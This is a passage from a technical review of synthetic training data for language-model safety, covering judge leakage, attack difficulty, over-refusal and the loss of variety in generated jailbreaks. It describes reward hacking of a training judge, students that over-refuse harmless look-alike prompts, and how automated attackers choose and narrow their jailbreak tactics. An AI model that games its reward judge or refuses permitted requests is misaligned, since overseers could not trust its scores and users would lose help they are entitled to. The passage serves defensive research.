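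One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes close to measuring the effect. Each model chose the better of two sampled replies to each prompt, rather than writing its own. The team trained a student on each model's choices, and the same models then judged the students. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student imitated a model's answers. Choosing examples therefore seems to pass on less of a judge's preferences than writing them. But the experiment used a single round of training on general questions, whereas in self-play the student can keep adjusting to the judge's mistakes for hundreds of steps.

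### Three checks from Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that their student did not simply learn to please WildGuard. They offer three pieces of evidence.

They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. Attack success on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the student trained with WildGuard and 86.4% for the original model. The new student did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 measures, but slightly worse on both tests of answering harmless prompts. The gains therefore don't depend on training with WildGuard itself, though they could still reflect mistakes that the two guard models share, and the team tried this on only one student.

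Separate judges also scored the adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes its approach in response to the student. The HarmBench classifier scored two of these attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN. GPT-4o scored X-Teaming, and also planned the X-Teaming attacks. The success rate of every attack fell for all three Qwen students. For the 7-billion-parameter student, it fell from 30.5% to 18.5% with PAIR, but only from 88% to 80% with X-Teaming, a difference of four out of 50 harmful behaviours. The improvement therefore also appears with judges other than WildGuard. But these tests used different attacks as well as different judges, so they can't show how much WildGuard exaggerated the gains on the other tests.

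The last argument is that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use preset labels instead of a guard model. These labels rule out errors in judging whether a prompt is harmful, but the student's replies still have to be judged. Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that a harmfulness or refusal classifier did this. *Tulu 3* describes using WildGuard for this on XSTest and DAN. Liu and colleagues probably kept that setup, in which case this check still relies on the training judge. They also say that Self-RedTeam improved on all four benchmarks, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

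Paulus and colleagues provide some outside evidence, having evaluated the 7-billion-parameter student with GPT-4o as the judge. They found large drops in attack success on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, in roughly the same proportion as Liu and colleagues. On DAN they found no change, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, so WildGuard was not necessarily wrong. Still, DAN is one of the tests that Liu and colleagues present as independent of the judge.

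Reward hacking is unlikely to explain all of Self-RedTeam's improvement, because so many judges detected the improvement. But every check used a model to read the replies, so the checks would miss any mistake that all the models make. Liu and colleagues did not report having people label a sample of the replies.

### What an independent test needs

The final judge should have had no part in writing, filtering or rewarding the training data, or in choosing which version of the student to keep. The developer also needs to know what data the judge was trained on, since leakage can pass through an intermediate model. Developers often can't find this out for commercial models, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

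It helps to have the training judge and an outside judge score the same replies from before and after training. Suppose the share of harmful replies falls from 40% to 10% by the training judge's scores, and from 38% to 25% by the outside judge's. The student probably improved, but 17 points of the 30-point drop appear only in the training judge's scores and need an explanation. This comparison is possible only if the attacks are the same before and after training.

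People then need to label some of the replies without knowing which model wrote them or how the judges scored them. The sample should cover replies on which the judges disagree, but it also has to include replies that every judge called harmless, because the judges may all have missed the same harmful ones. If people find no harm in 300 randomly chosen replies that every judge called harmless, the harmful share of all such replies is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). With a sample of 30, they could only conclude that it is probably below about 10%.

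Human labels also contain errors. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three annotators for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. They were judging general quality, and a precise definition of harm should improve agreement, but a safety test still needs at least two people to label each reply and a way to settle disagreements.

Human labels can also be used to correct the judge. Li and colleagues used comparisons labelled by people to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred replies from its own side than from the other. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce this bias, which went from 17.8 to 18.3. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of similar examples lowered the bias to 7.3.

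## Examples that are too easy or too hard

An example can have the right label and still teach the student almost nothing, because the student already handles the prompt or because the training method has no good reply to reinforce. Difficulty depends on the student, since a burglary request framed as fiction may fool one assistant every time and another never. A useful measure of difficulty is therefore the harmful rate, the share of a student's rollouts (sampled replies) on one prompt that the judge marks harmful. If the judge marks 16 of 64 rollouts harmful, the rate is 25%. The rate changes as the student learns, and it includes any mistakes the judge makes.

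### Why both extremes teach little

The effect is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to one prompt and compares them. The training signal for each reply is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the reply's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the spread of the rewards. If all the replies earn the same reward, every Aᵢ is zero and the group teaches nothing. For eight replies and a harmful rate of p, the chance of this is

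p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) gives the general formula for mathematics problems, where p is the share of correct answers. The same formula applies to any reward with two values.

| Harmful rate | Chance that all eight replies get the same label |
|---|---|
| 1/64 (1.6%) | 88% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that makes the student fail 95% of the time is as uninformative as one that makes it fail 5% of the time. A group split evenly between successes and failures is best. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible update grows with the spread of the rewards, which is greatest when half the replies succeed.

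Training results are consistent with this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on only 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the original model dominated the updates. However, mixed groups of correct and incorrect attempts do not guarantee progress. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 problems on which training made slow progress and found that 35 had produced mixed groups at least as often as the average problem the model learned.

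Examples that are too easy or too hard also cause trouble in supervised fine-tuning, even though it has no groups. If the student would refuse anyway, the loss on a refusal is already low and the weights barely change. If the student always complies, it produces no safe reply to train on, so a teacher has to write one.

Another solution is to compare the student with a copy of itself that sees the undisguised request. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, let the student reply to an attack and then compare the two models' probabilities at each position in that reply. The loss at one position is

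Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over possible next tokens v, p is the student's probability and q is the copy's. The loss is high when the student favours a token that the copy considers unlikely, such as one that continues the harmful instructions. A prompt that breaks the student every time is therefore still useful, as long as the copy refuses the plain request.

A student can be unsafe even if a sample of its replies contains no harmful ones. If the true harmful rate is 1/64, then 64 rollouts will contain no harmful reply about 36.5% of the time. After 64 rollouts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6% (with 95% confidence). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), plain harmful requests rarely worked when the model answered once. But when 100 answers were sampled for each of 50 such requests, manual inspection found at least one success for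 about 42% of the requests. Developers lose little by leaving prompts that never drew a harmful reply out of the training data, but they should not count those prompts as proof of safety.

### Training on the hardest attacks

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used the harmful rate to choose training data. They took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 replies to each from two students, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Three guard models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3) voted on every reply.

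| Replies to the prompt | 8B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Sometimes harmful | 2,388 | 2,488 |
| Always harmful | 5 | 8 |

Only the prompts in the middle row were usable, because each target answer was a student reply that the judges had rated harmless. Most of these prompts were still easy. In the lower half of the 8B student's usable prompts, 76% had led to at most three harmful replies out of 64, and 39% had led to exactly one.

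The roughly 466 prompts with a single failure are hard to interpret. By a standard statistical estimate, another 64 rollouts on each of the 2,607 "never harmful" prompts would produce about the same number of harmful replies, so which group a prompt falls into is partly chance. Some of the single failures may also be judge errors. If the vote wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, and its mistakes were independent, about 27% of prompts with only harmless replies would get at least one false positive in 64 rollouts.

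Gupta and colleagues then trained each student on several datasets. "Hard" contained the half of the usable prompts with the highest harmful rates, about 9% or more for the 8B student. "Random" contained a random half. The two mixed versions alternated these attacks one to one with harmless look-alikes, each paired with a helpful reply from the student. A control used only ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak's test prompts, the share of its harmless look-alikes that the student refused, and the share of plain harmless prompts that the student refused on another test, WildGuardMix.

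| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
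| Hard, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on attacks alone made both students refuse most look-alikes and many plain prompts. Hard and random attacks had almost the same effect, so the main cause was probably the lack of harmless examples in the same style rather than the difficulty of the attacks. The control refused far fewer look-alikes, which rules out fine-tuning in general as the main cause. However, the control also cut the success rate of attacks on the 3B student from 20.1% to 11.8%, so some of that student's improvement may have little to do with attack data.

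Difficulty mattered more once the data included harmless look-alikes. For the 8B student, choosing the hardest attacks prevented about three more harmful replies per 100 attacks than choosing at random, but it led to 19 more refusals per 100 look-alikes. For the 3B student, the figures were about three and 14. Choosing the hardest attacks could be a poor choice for a product whose users send many more look-alikes than attacks.

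Signal detection theory offers a way to separate better judgment from a greater general tendency to refuse. Its measure d′ can be calculated here as

d′ = z(share of attacks without a harmful reply) + z(share of look-alikes answered)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the student distinguishes the two kinds of prompt better. For the 8B student, d′ was 1.96 before training, 1.05 after training on hard attacks alone, 1.66 with the hard mix and 1.94 with the random mix. For the 3B student, it fell from 1.91 to about 1.4 with either mix. By this rough measure, none of the four attack datasets made either student better at telling attacks from look-alikes. They mainly made the students refuse more.

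The same three judges chose the data and scored the safety results, so the final test would miss any kind of harm that all three overlooked. WildGuard alone selected the helpful replies to look-alikes and later measured refusals. Judge error alone is unlikely to explain the large changes, but the three-point advantage of hard over random attacks needs checking by other judges or by people.

### Where uneven difficulty comes from

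Plain harmful requests are one source of examples that are too easy, because most tuned assistants already refuse them. Before any extra training, Gupta and colleagues' 8B student gave harmful replies to only 1.1% of the prompts in ClearHarm, a test of clearly harmful requests. Disguised requests can also be too easy, since more than half of the 5,000 WildJailbreak attacks never worked in 64 tries.

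A teacher may also write weak attacks in some categories. If its attacks about fraud are poor, they will all fail, and the student's harmful rate will look low even if better attacks would succeed. For example, GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, has had less training on attacks that use images, so its failed image attacks are weaker evidence that a defender is safe.

Gaps in the training data can have a similar effect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted the prompts in a training set and three safety tests by type of harm. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts. After ordinary training, students gave harmful replies to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the other categories. The data came from public datasets rather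 than a single teacher, but a teacher that produces few examples of a category would leave the same kind of gap.

The number of examples is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. Child sexual abuse made up 0.9% of the training prompts, but the students gave no harmful replies in that category. Developers therefore need to measure the rate of harmful replies in each category as well as count the examples.

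Filters can push difficulty the other way. A success threshold like ADVSAFE's removes failed attacks, but a single success is a poor estimate of a prompt's harmful rate. An attacker that makes many attempts will sometimes succeed with a prompt that works only once in 64 tries, and the pipeline will store that prompt alongside attacks that nearly always work. Agreement filters can also remove hard cases because the judges disagree about them.

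### Weak attacks for training, strong ones for testing

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran some of GPT-Red's attacks several times each against a defender and divided them by average success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in this set and in every other withheld set.

Splitting the attacks by strength makes the test harder than a random split would. The result also suggests that training on weaker attacks can help a student resist stronger ones, so a developer may not need to train on the strongest attacks available. But it does not show that weaker attacks are better training data, because Wallace and colleagues did not report a comparison with a model trained on the stronger half or on a random half. GPT-Red wrote both halves, so a student that resists its strongest attacks may have learned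 to recognise its methods and could still fail against another attacker.

### Keeping difficulty up to date

A difficulty score goes out of date as the student improves. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in methods that score all the prompts between stages of training, since the student changes before the next scoring. The 2025 method DAPO instead samples extra prompts at each step and discards any whose replies all earned the same reward. This always uses current results but takes a lot of computation. In Sha and colleagues' mathematics experiments, DAPO generated 8,256 replies on average to obtain 3,840 for training.

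Sha and colleagues tried to avoid this waste by predicting difficulty. They had a smaller model answer each problem 16 times in advance, used its success rate as a first estimate, and then updated that estimate with the student's own results. During the first ten steps, only 13.8% of groups had identical rewards, compared with 37.9% when the prompts were chosen at random. Adding the method to DAPO reduced the number of replies needed by 10.6% but left final accuracy on the main test unchanged at 60.5%. A smaller model may be a poor guide to difficulty in safety training, since different students can fail on different attacks.

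In safety training, a developer can also generate new attacks instead of only re-scoring old ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack the latest student at the start of every round and train only on replies that a judge scores as harmful, which automatically excludes prompts the student has learned to handle. On two base models, their students resisted attacks better than students trained with DAT, an earlier method, but some over-refusal remained.

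Dropping old attacks completely could make the student forget how to resist them. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system on four models. The system can mix examples from earlier safety training with new attacks on the current model, and it accepts an update only if safety improves while instruction-following and over-refusal stay within set limits. The average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack absent from training, fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. The system also searches for the best training method and data mixture in each round, so new attacks may explain only part of this large improvement.

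### Quotas and matched harmless prompts

Updating the scores does not prevent one category from filling the dataset. Quotas can, by setting how many examples come from each category, label or level of difficulty. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, combined several of these controls in training a guard model. They aimed for 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline examples, and limited the most common of nine risk categories. After an initial stage of training, the guard model labelled each example three times:

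- If all three labels were correct, the example needed no further training.
- If all three were wrong, the model trained on a correct answer with reasoning.
- If the results were mixed, the model learned to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones.

This matches the training method to the difficulty, but three attempts give only a rough measure of it. A model that labels an example correctly 80% of the time will get it right three times in a row about 51% of the time, so the pipeline would treat many examples as mastered when the model is still unreliable on them. The quotas also left few disguised attacks, which made up only 1.35% of the final 811,897 examples. DT-Guard reached an average F1 score of 0.886 on ten tests of prompts, compared with 0.852 for the larger Qwen3Guard-8B. The two models also differed in their training data and use of reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show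 how much the quotas helped or hurt.

Harmless prompts need to match the attacks. Nearly half of *HaloGuard 1.0*'s data consists of boundary records meant to do this. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested the idea by extracting harmless phrases and ideas from the harmful training prompts and building 248 harmless prompts around them. These prompts limited over-refusal much better than about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, and the students still became safer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used ordinary conversations to preserve their students' helpfulness, which may partly explain the over-refusal that remained.

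Matched prompts do not solve every kind of over-blocking. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model that reads replies as they appear and sometimes flags a safe reply because of the prompt. It may do so at the first token, before the reply has any content. Adding harmless prompts does not remove this error. The training data has to pair a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, so that the prompt alone no longer predicts the label.

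### Does it help to go from easy to hard?

Curriculum learning presents easier examples before harder ones. Kumar and colleagues tested it with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They measured difficulty by comparing the untrained student's reply with both:

m = similarity to the safe reply − similarity to the unsafe reply

A high m means the student already answers much as it should, so the example is easy. The students were versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi models without their built-in safety training. The table gives the average rate of harmful replies for the three students on three safety tests.

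| Training order | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Random (standard DPO) | 23.5% |
| Easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Growing pool that starts with easy examples | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | 9.9% |

Sorting the examples alone lowered the rate by about four points. The best method lowered it by nearly 14, but it changed more than the order. A growing pool of examples repeats the early ones more often, and the staged methods also reset the reference model, the fixed copy that keeps the student from changing too much. None of the five methods made these changes without an easy-to-hard order, so it is unclear how much of the larger reduction came from the order.

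Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2% for both standard DPO and the best method. However, XSTest consists of short, plain questions, and Gupta and colleagues' student models had the most trouble with long harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to clean their data and to judge the results. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies, and nearly all its errors were harmful replies it missed.

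Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering arithmetic and logic problems by difficulty. They tried easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, keeping the amount of training fixed. On the hardest problems in one arithmetic set, for example, a small Llama model scored 27% after reinforcement learning in random order and 28% after going from easy to hard. The result may not carry over to safety, because these were artificial problems with exact answers, and their difficulty depended on the number of steps rather than on the student's own mistakes.

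In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the hard datasets ran from the hardest attack to the easiest, while the random ones had no such order. Some of the difference between hard and random training may therefore come from the order of the prompts rather than the choice of them. Sorting takes little enough effort to be worth trying with preference training, but the evidence for matching the harmless prompts to the attacks is stronger.

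## Loss of variety in generated attacks and answers

A dataset can have correct labels and well-chosen difficulty and still consist mostly of a few attacks, reworded. Suppose a developer asks a teacher for 1,000 disguised versions of the burglary request, and 700 of them present the break-in as a scene in a novel. The student gets plenty of practice with that disguise and very little with others. This is distributional narrowing, in which generated data covers fewer topics, tactics and phrasings than the real inputs it is meant to represent.

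Variety can be lost at almost every step. A teacher model tends to reuse the same phrasing, so prompting it repeatedly tends to produce the same idea with small changes. A short list of seeds limits the attacks' topics. TriPlay-RL's attacker, for example, starts from only 200 harmful requests. A judge that keeps only the prompts it classifies as harmful will discard unfamiliar kinds of harm along with the failed attacks. Gaps in one teacher's data also carry over to any later teacher trained on that data.

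Training the attacker with rewards narrows the data further. Suppose one tactic fools a fixed defender 60% of the time and another 50%, and each success earns a reward of 1. An attacker that maximises its reward will use only the first tactic. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model does little to prevent this. In theory, the best policy under that penalty multiplies each attack's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the attack's expected reward and β is the penalty's weight. With β at 0.01, as in Self-RedTeam, if the two tactics began equally common, the first would become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as common as the second. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still shifts the attacker towards the more successful tactic.

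### Three measures of variety

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording in a dataset. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text against the rest of the dataset and averages the results. The score ranges from near 0 when the texts overlap little to near 1 when they are almost copies. A low score does not guarantee a variety of ideas, because translations of one burglary prompt into 20 languages would share hardly any words while describing the same attack.

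Embedding similarity comes closer to comparing meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

a · b / (|a| |b|)

Averaging this over many pairs gives a score for the dataset. The score can detect paraphrases that Self-BLEU misses, but it depends heavily on subject matter. If a teacher put burglary, arson and fraud into the same fictional frame, the prompts could score as varied even though they all used the same tactic.

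The effective number of tactics measures that directly. A person or a model assigns each attack to a tactic, and the formula is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If an attacker uses k tactics equally often, the result is exactly k. Now suppose that 86.3% of attacks use one tactic and the remaining 13.7% are spread evenly over five others, at 2.74% each. The entropy is

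−0.863 ln 0.863 − 5 × 0.0274 ln 0.0274 ≈ 0.127 + 0.493 = 0.620

and e^0.620 is about 1.9. The attacker uses six tactics, but its attacks are about as varied as if it used two equally often. This measure depends on the list of tactics, since a classifier will force a new tactic into the nearest existing category. It also ignores what the attacks are about.

### Attackers that settle on one tactic

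Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained through their self-play system, Self-RedTeam, with one trained against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort both attackers' attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, and its effective number of tactics was 1.9. The self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time, and its effective number was 4.6, which is a large improvement but still a small part of the 35.

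The attacker with the fixed defender also narrowed its subjects, and kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when its seeds were about something else. Its rewrites kept the seed's class less often than the self-play attacker's did, so it won partly by changing the question. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity.

Self-play probably helps keep attacks varied because a tactic the attacker relies on stops working once the defender learns to resist it. But an adapting defender was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, the attacks became the least varied of all the versions they compared.

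They also argue that the self-play attacks are more novel, because the base model predicted them less accurately. Its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 24.74 on these attacks and 8.62 on the other attacker's. But odd wording also raises perplexity, so the count of tactics is better evidence here.

OpenAI found a similar problem while developing GPT-Red. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was also learning. Wallace and colleagues reduced the problem by adding many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. No single tactic works well on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses.

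GPT-Red's developers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned several strategies. The test does not show how many strategies it had for any one defender. The developers also read the finished GPT-Red's attacks to judge their variety, and found strong variety even among repeated attempts at the same task.

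### A penalty for repetition

A more direct approach is to make repetition costly. TriPlay-RL, which trains attacker, defender and judge in turn, compares each successful attack with a pool of earlier successes. If B is its Self-BLEU against the pool and C is its embedding similarity, the penalty is meant to be

w₁(e^(kB) − 1) + w₂(e^(kC) − 1)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and k is ln(11/6), or about 0.61. The exponential makes close copies especially expensive. Before weighting, a similarity of 0.5 costs 0.35 and a similarity of 1 costs 0.83.

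However, the equations in Tan and colleagues' paper put a minus sign in front of both similarity terms. A similarity of 1 then gives a penalty of 6/11 − 1, or −0.45, and because the reward subtracts the penalty, an exact copy would earn a bonus of 0.45. Code that followed the printed equations would therefore train the attacker to repeat itself. The minus signs are probably a misprint, because the paper's diversity score uses the same two terms, and its reported values, all between 0 and 1, are possible only if the terms are positive.

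The experiment below removes the penalty, the training of the other two roles, or both. A diversity score of 0 means near-identical attacks. The last two columns give the attacker's success rate against two models.

| Attacker's training | Diversity | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roles train, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| All roles train, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
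| Only the attacker trains, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Only the attacker trains, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Training the other roles increased variety far more than the penalty did. The penalty raised the variety score by 0.074 when all the roles were trained and by 0.152 when only the attacker was. These gains may overstate the increase in useful variety, because the score measures the same quantities that the penalty encourages.

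The attacker that repeated fixed templates had the highest success rate against the weaker model, at 98.2%, but almost always failed against the stronger one. (The paper's table gives its success rate against the stronger model as 0.2%, while the text gives 2.8%.) A developer who tested only on the weaker model might therefore not notice the collapse, and would choose the worst attacker in the table. Tan and colleagues also found that training against several defenders produced a stronger attacker than training against one, on all three models they tested.

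### Wording, intent and tactic in a dataset

These experiments measure how varied the attacker's attacks are, but not whether that variety makes the student safer. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *TRIDENT*, which treats wording, harmful intent and tactic as separate kinds of variety.

TRIDENT-Core contains 26,311 requests with safe answers from GPT-4o-mini. The teacher, a Llama model without safety training, generates scenarios for 14 areas of harm, then characters who might appear in them, and writes each request in the voice of one character. It also generates acquaintances of the characters to reach subjects outside the original list. Llama Guard 3 discards requests it classifies as safe, and a BLEU filter removes those too similar to earlier ones. The 14 areas come largely from Llama Guard's own policy, so requests about a harm it overlooks are unlikely to pass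 the filter, however varied the characters are. A second set, TRIDENT-Edge, adds six families of jailbreak tactics.

Self-BLEU can miss large differences in the variety of intents behind requests. TRIDENT-Core has a Self-BLEU of 0.04, the same as Anthropic's human-written attacks and WildChat, a set of harmful requests from real ChatGPT users. Wu and colleagues sorted the requests into 100 kinds of intent and reported the entropy for each dataset. These entropies convert to effective numbers of about 74 intents for TRIDENT-Core, 46 for the Anthropic set and 47 for WildChat.

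They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions of the data with less variety. The table gives the share of attacks that drew an extremely harmful reply, averaged over seven tests in each experiment. The tests differ between the two experiments, so the figures are comparable only within each one.

| Experiment | Training data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | None | 27% |
| Wording | Requests chosen for similar wording | 19% |
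| Wording | Requests rewritten in simpler words | 19% |
| Wording | TRIDENT-Core | 12% |
| Tactics | None | 37% |
| Tactics | Past-tense rewriting only | 24% |
| Tactics | One family of mixed rewrites only | 20% |
| Tactics | TRIDENT-Edge (all six families) | 10% |

For intent, one student trained on two areas of harm and another on all 14. The first did slightly better in its two areas and worse in the others, as one would expect if students learn mainly about the harms in their training data.

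On a test that put its requests in the past tense, the student trained on TRIDENT-Edge, which covers all six families of tactics, failed on 3% of requests, compared with 12% for the student trained only on past-tense attacks. Past-tense training did not help at all on another test, which used personas. But the training sets also differ in how their attacks were selected. Rewritten attacks had to get past Llama-3.1-8B to enter TRIDENT-Edge, while the single-tactic sets apparently had no such requirement, so some of the gain may come from selecting attacks that worked on the student.

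The wording experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording either. Requests with similar wording are often about similar things, so choosing them probably reduced the variety of intents too. All these results concern replies to harmful requests, so they don't measure over-refusal.

Variety in the prompts cannot make up for poor answers. In the main comparison, where every dataset supplied 3,000 examples, the student trained on the Anthropic set failed 32% of the time and the student trained on WildChat failed 17% of the time, although the two sets were about equally varied in wording and intents. Much of the difference is probably due to the replies, because the Anthropic set came with its own while TRIDENT's pipeline wrote new ones for WildChat.

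### One teacher or several

Using more teachers can add variety, but models from different companies share many habits and mistakes. The 74 open models that write the pairs of risky and harmless examples in *SingGuard-NSFA* therefore provide much less than 74 times the variety of one.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared training on answers from one model with training on answers from several, using general instruction data rather than safety data. They took questions from Dolly, a public dataset with human-written answers. For each of three model sizes, they generated one set of answers with a single Llama model and another with four models from different families. The students were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

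The human answers were shorter than the generated ones and overlapped less in wording, and their vocabulary grew much faster as the amount of text increased. Differences in meaning were small, perhaps because everyone was answering the same questions. Schaffelder and Gatt measured the effect on the smaller student by calculating the original model's perplexity on the student's replies. It was 1.26 after training on one small source, 1.38 after four and 2.68 after human answers. Going from one source to four therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap with human data. Training on several sources also made the student better at predicting human text than training on one did.

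The safety results do not consistently favour either choice. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can accidentally weaken refusals, so the team attacked every student with harmful questions inside known jailbreaks and counted the replies that a Llama judge rated as both high in quality and seriously harmful. Across the four versions of the 8B model (one source, four sources, human data and no training), 39.4% of replies fell into this group, and the version trained on a single small source wrote 36.3% of them. If each version answered the same number of prompts, about 57% of the single-source version's replies were in this group.

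With the 70B student, a single source became less risky as its size increased from small to medium, while several sources became riskier as they got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may refuse in different ways and give the student conflicting examples. The experiment also changed the model families along with the number of sources. The single source was always a Llama model, like the student and the judge, while the mixed sets added other families with different styles and safety training. Human answers also weakened refusals, but the resulting harmful replies were often of lower quality.

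A developer who combines teachers should therefore check how each one handles borderline requests. Varied phrasing is useful, but if the teachers disagree about which requests to refuse, the training labels become noisy.

### Does variety improve a detector?

Some detectors need examples of bad replies, which well-trained models rarely write. One way to get them is activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it writes. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. In its simplest form, the method averages the model's activations on bad examples, subtracts the average on good ones and uses the difference as a direction v. At each step, the activations h become

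h + λv

where λ sets the strength. The team steered a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a source document. It then replaced the bad examples in a detector's training data with the steered replies.

Stronger steering generally made the replies more alike. In seven of eight combinations of model and concept, a compression-based measure of variety across the set fell sharply as the steering strength λ rose. Variety of vocabulary within each reply fell less. A reviewer who reads replies one at a time could easily miss how similar they are, since each can look fine by itself.

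For every concept except toxicity, the best of the steered datasets produced a better detector than ordinary prompting did. But only 41 of the 136 steered datasets across the four concepts beat prompting. Luck probably helped the best ones, because each was picked from at least 28 attempts and compared with a single prompted dataset.

Deshpande and colleagues then tried to predict which datasets would work. They scored the replies on how strongly they showed the intended fault, how coherent they were and how varied they were, and took the harmonic mean, which is high only if all three scores are high. For unfaithfulness, the correlation between the combined score and the detector's performance was −0.05 without variety and at most 0.27 with it. For sycophancy, including variety raised the correlation from 0.38 to at most 0.43. The three-part score had higher correlations, 0.62 to 0.65, in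 a further experiment that steered only one layer of the model.

These results support including variety in the score, but they are weaker evidence than TRIDENT's that variety causes better detection, because changing λ alters all three qualities at once. Coherence alone also had a correlation of 0.60 for unfaithfulness in the main runs, higher than that of any combined score.

### Repeated training on generated data

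If each generation of models trains on the last one's output, small losses can accumulate. This is usually called model collapse, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, including a sudden loss of quality, any loss of quality and the disappearance of rare cases. In one experiment, the error of an image model doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but another team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

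For safety data, the most relevant definition is the disappearance of rare cases. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 attacks contains one example of an unusual tactic. A new teacher trained on this set writes 1,000 more attacks, using each tactic as often as before on average. The chance that the unusual tactic doesn't appear at all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If every round replaces the previous data, a tactic that disappears can't return, and the chance that this one has disappeared by the fifth round is about 73%. Average quality might not change, so a developer who tested only on common attacks would see no problem.

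Keeping the original data prevents this particular loss, because the example stays in the pool. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions of model collapse assume developers discard all earlier data each round, which leading laboratories don't do when they train new models. They consider those scenarios avoidable but take the loss of rare cases seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, describing collapse as inevitable without real data, possible even with a small share of generated data, and nearly impossible to reverse.

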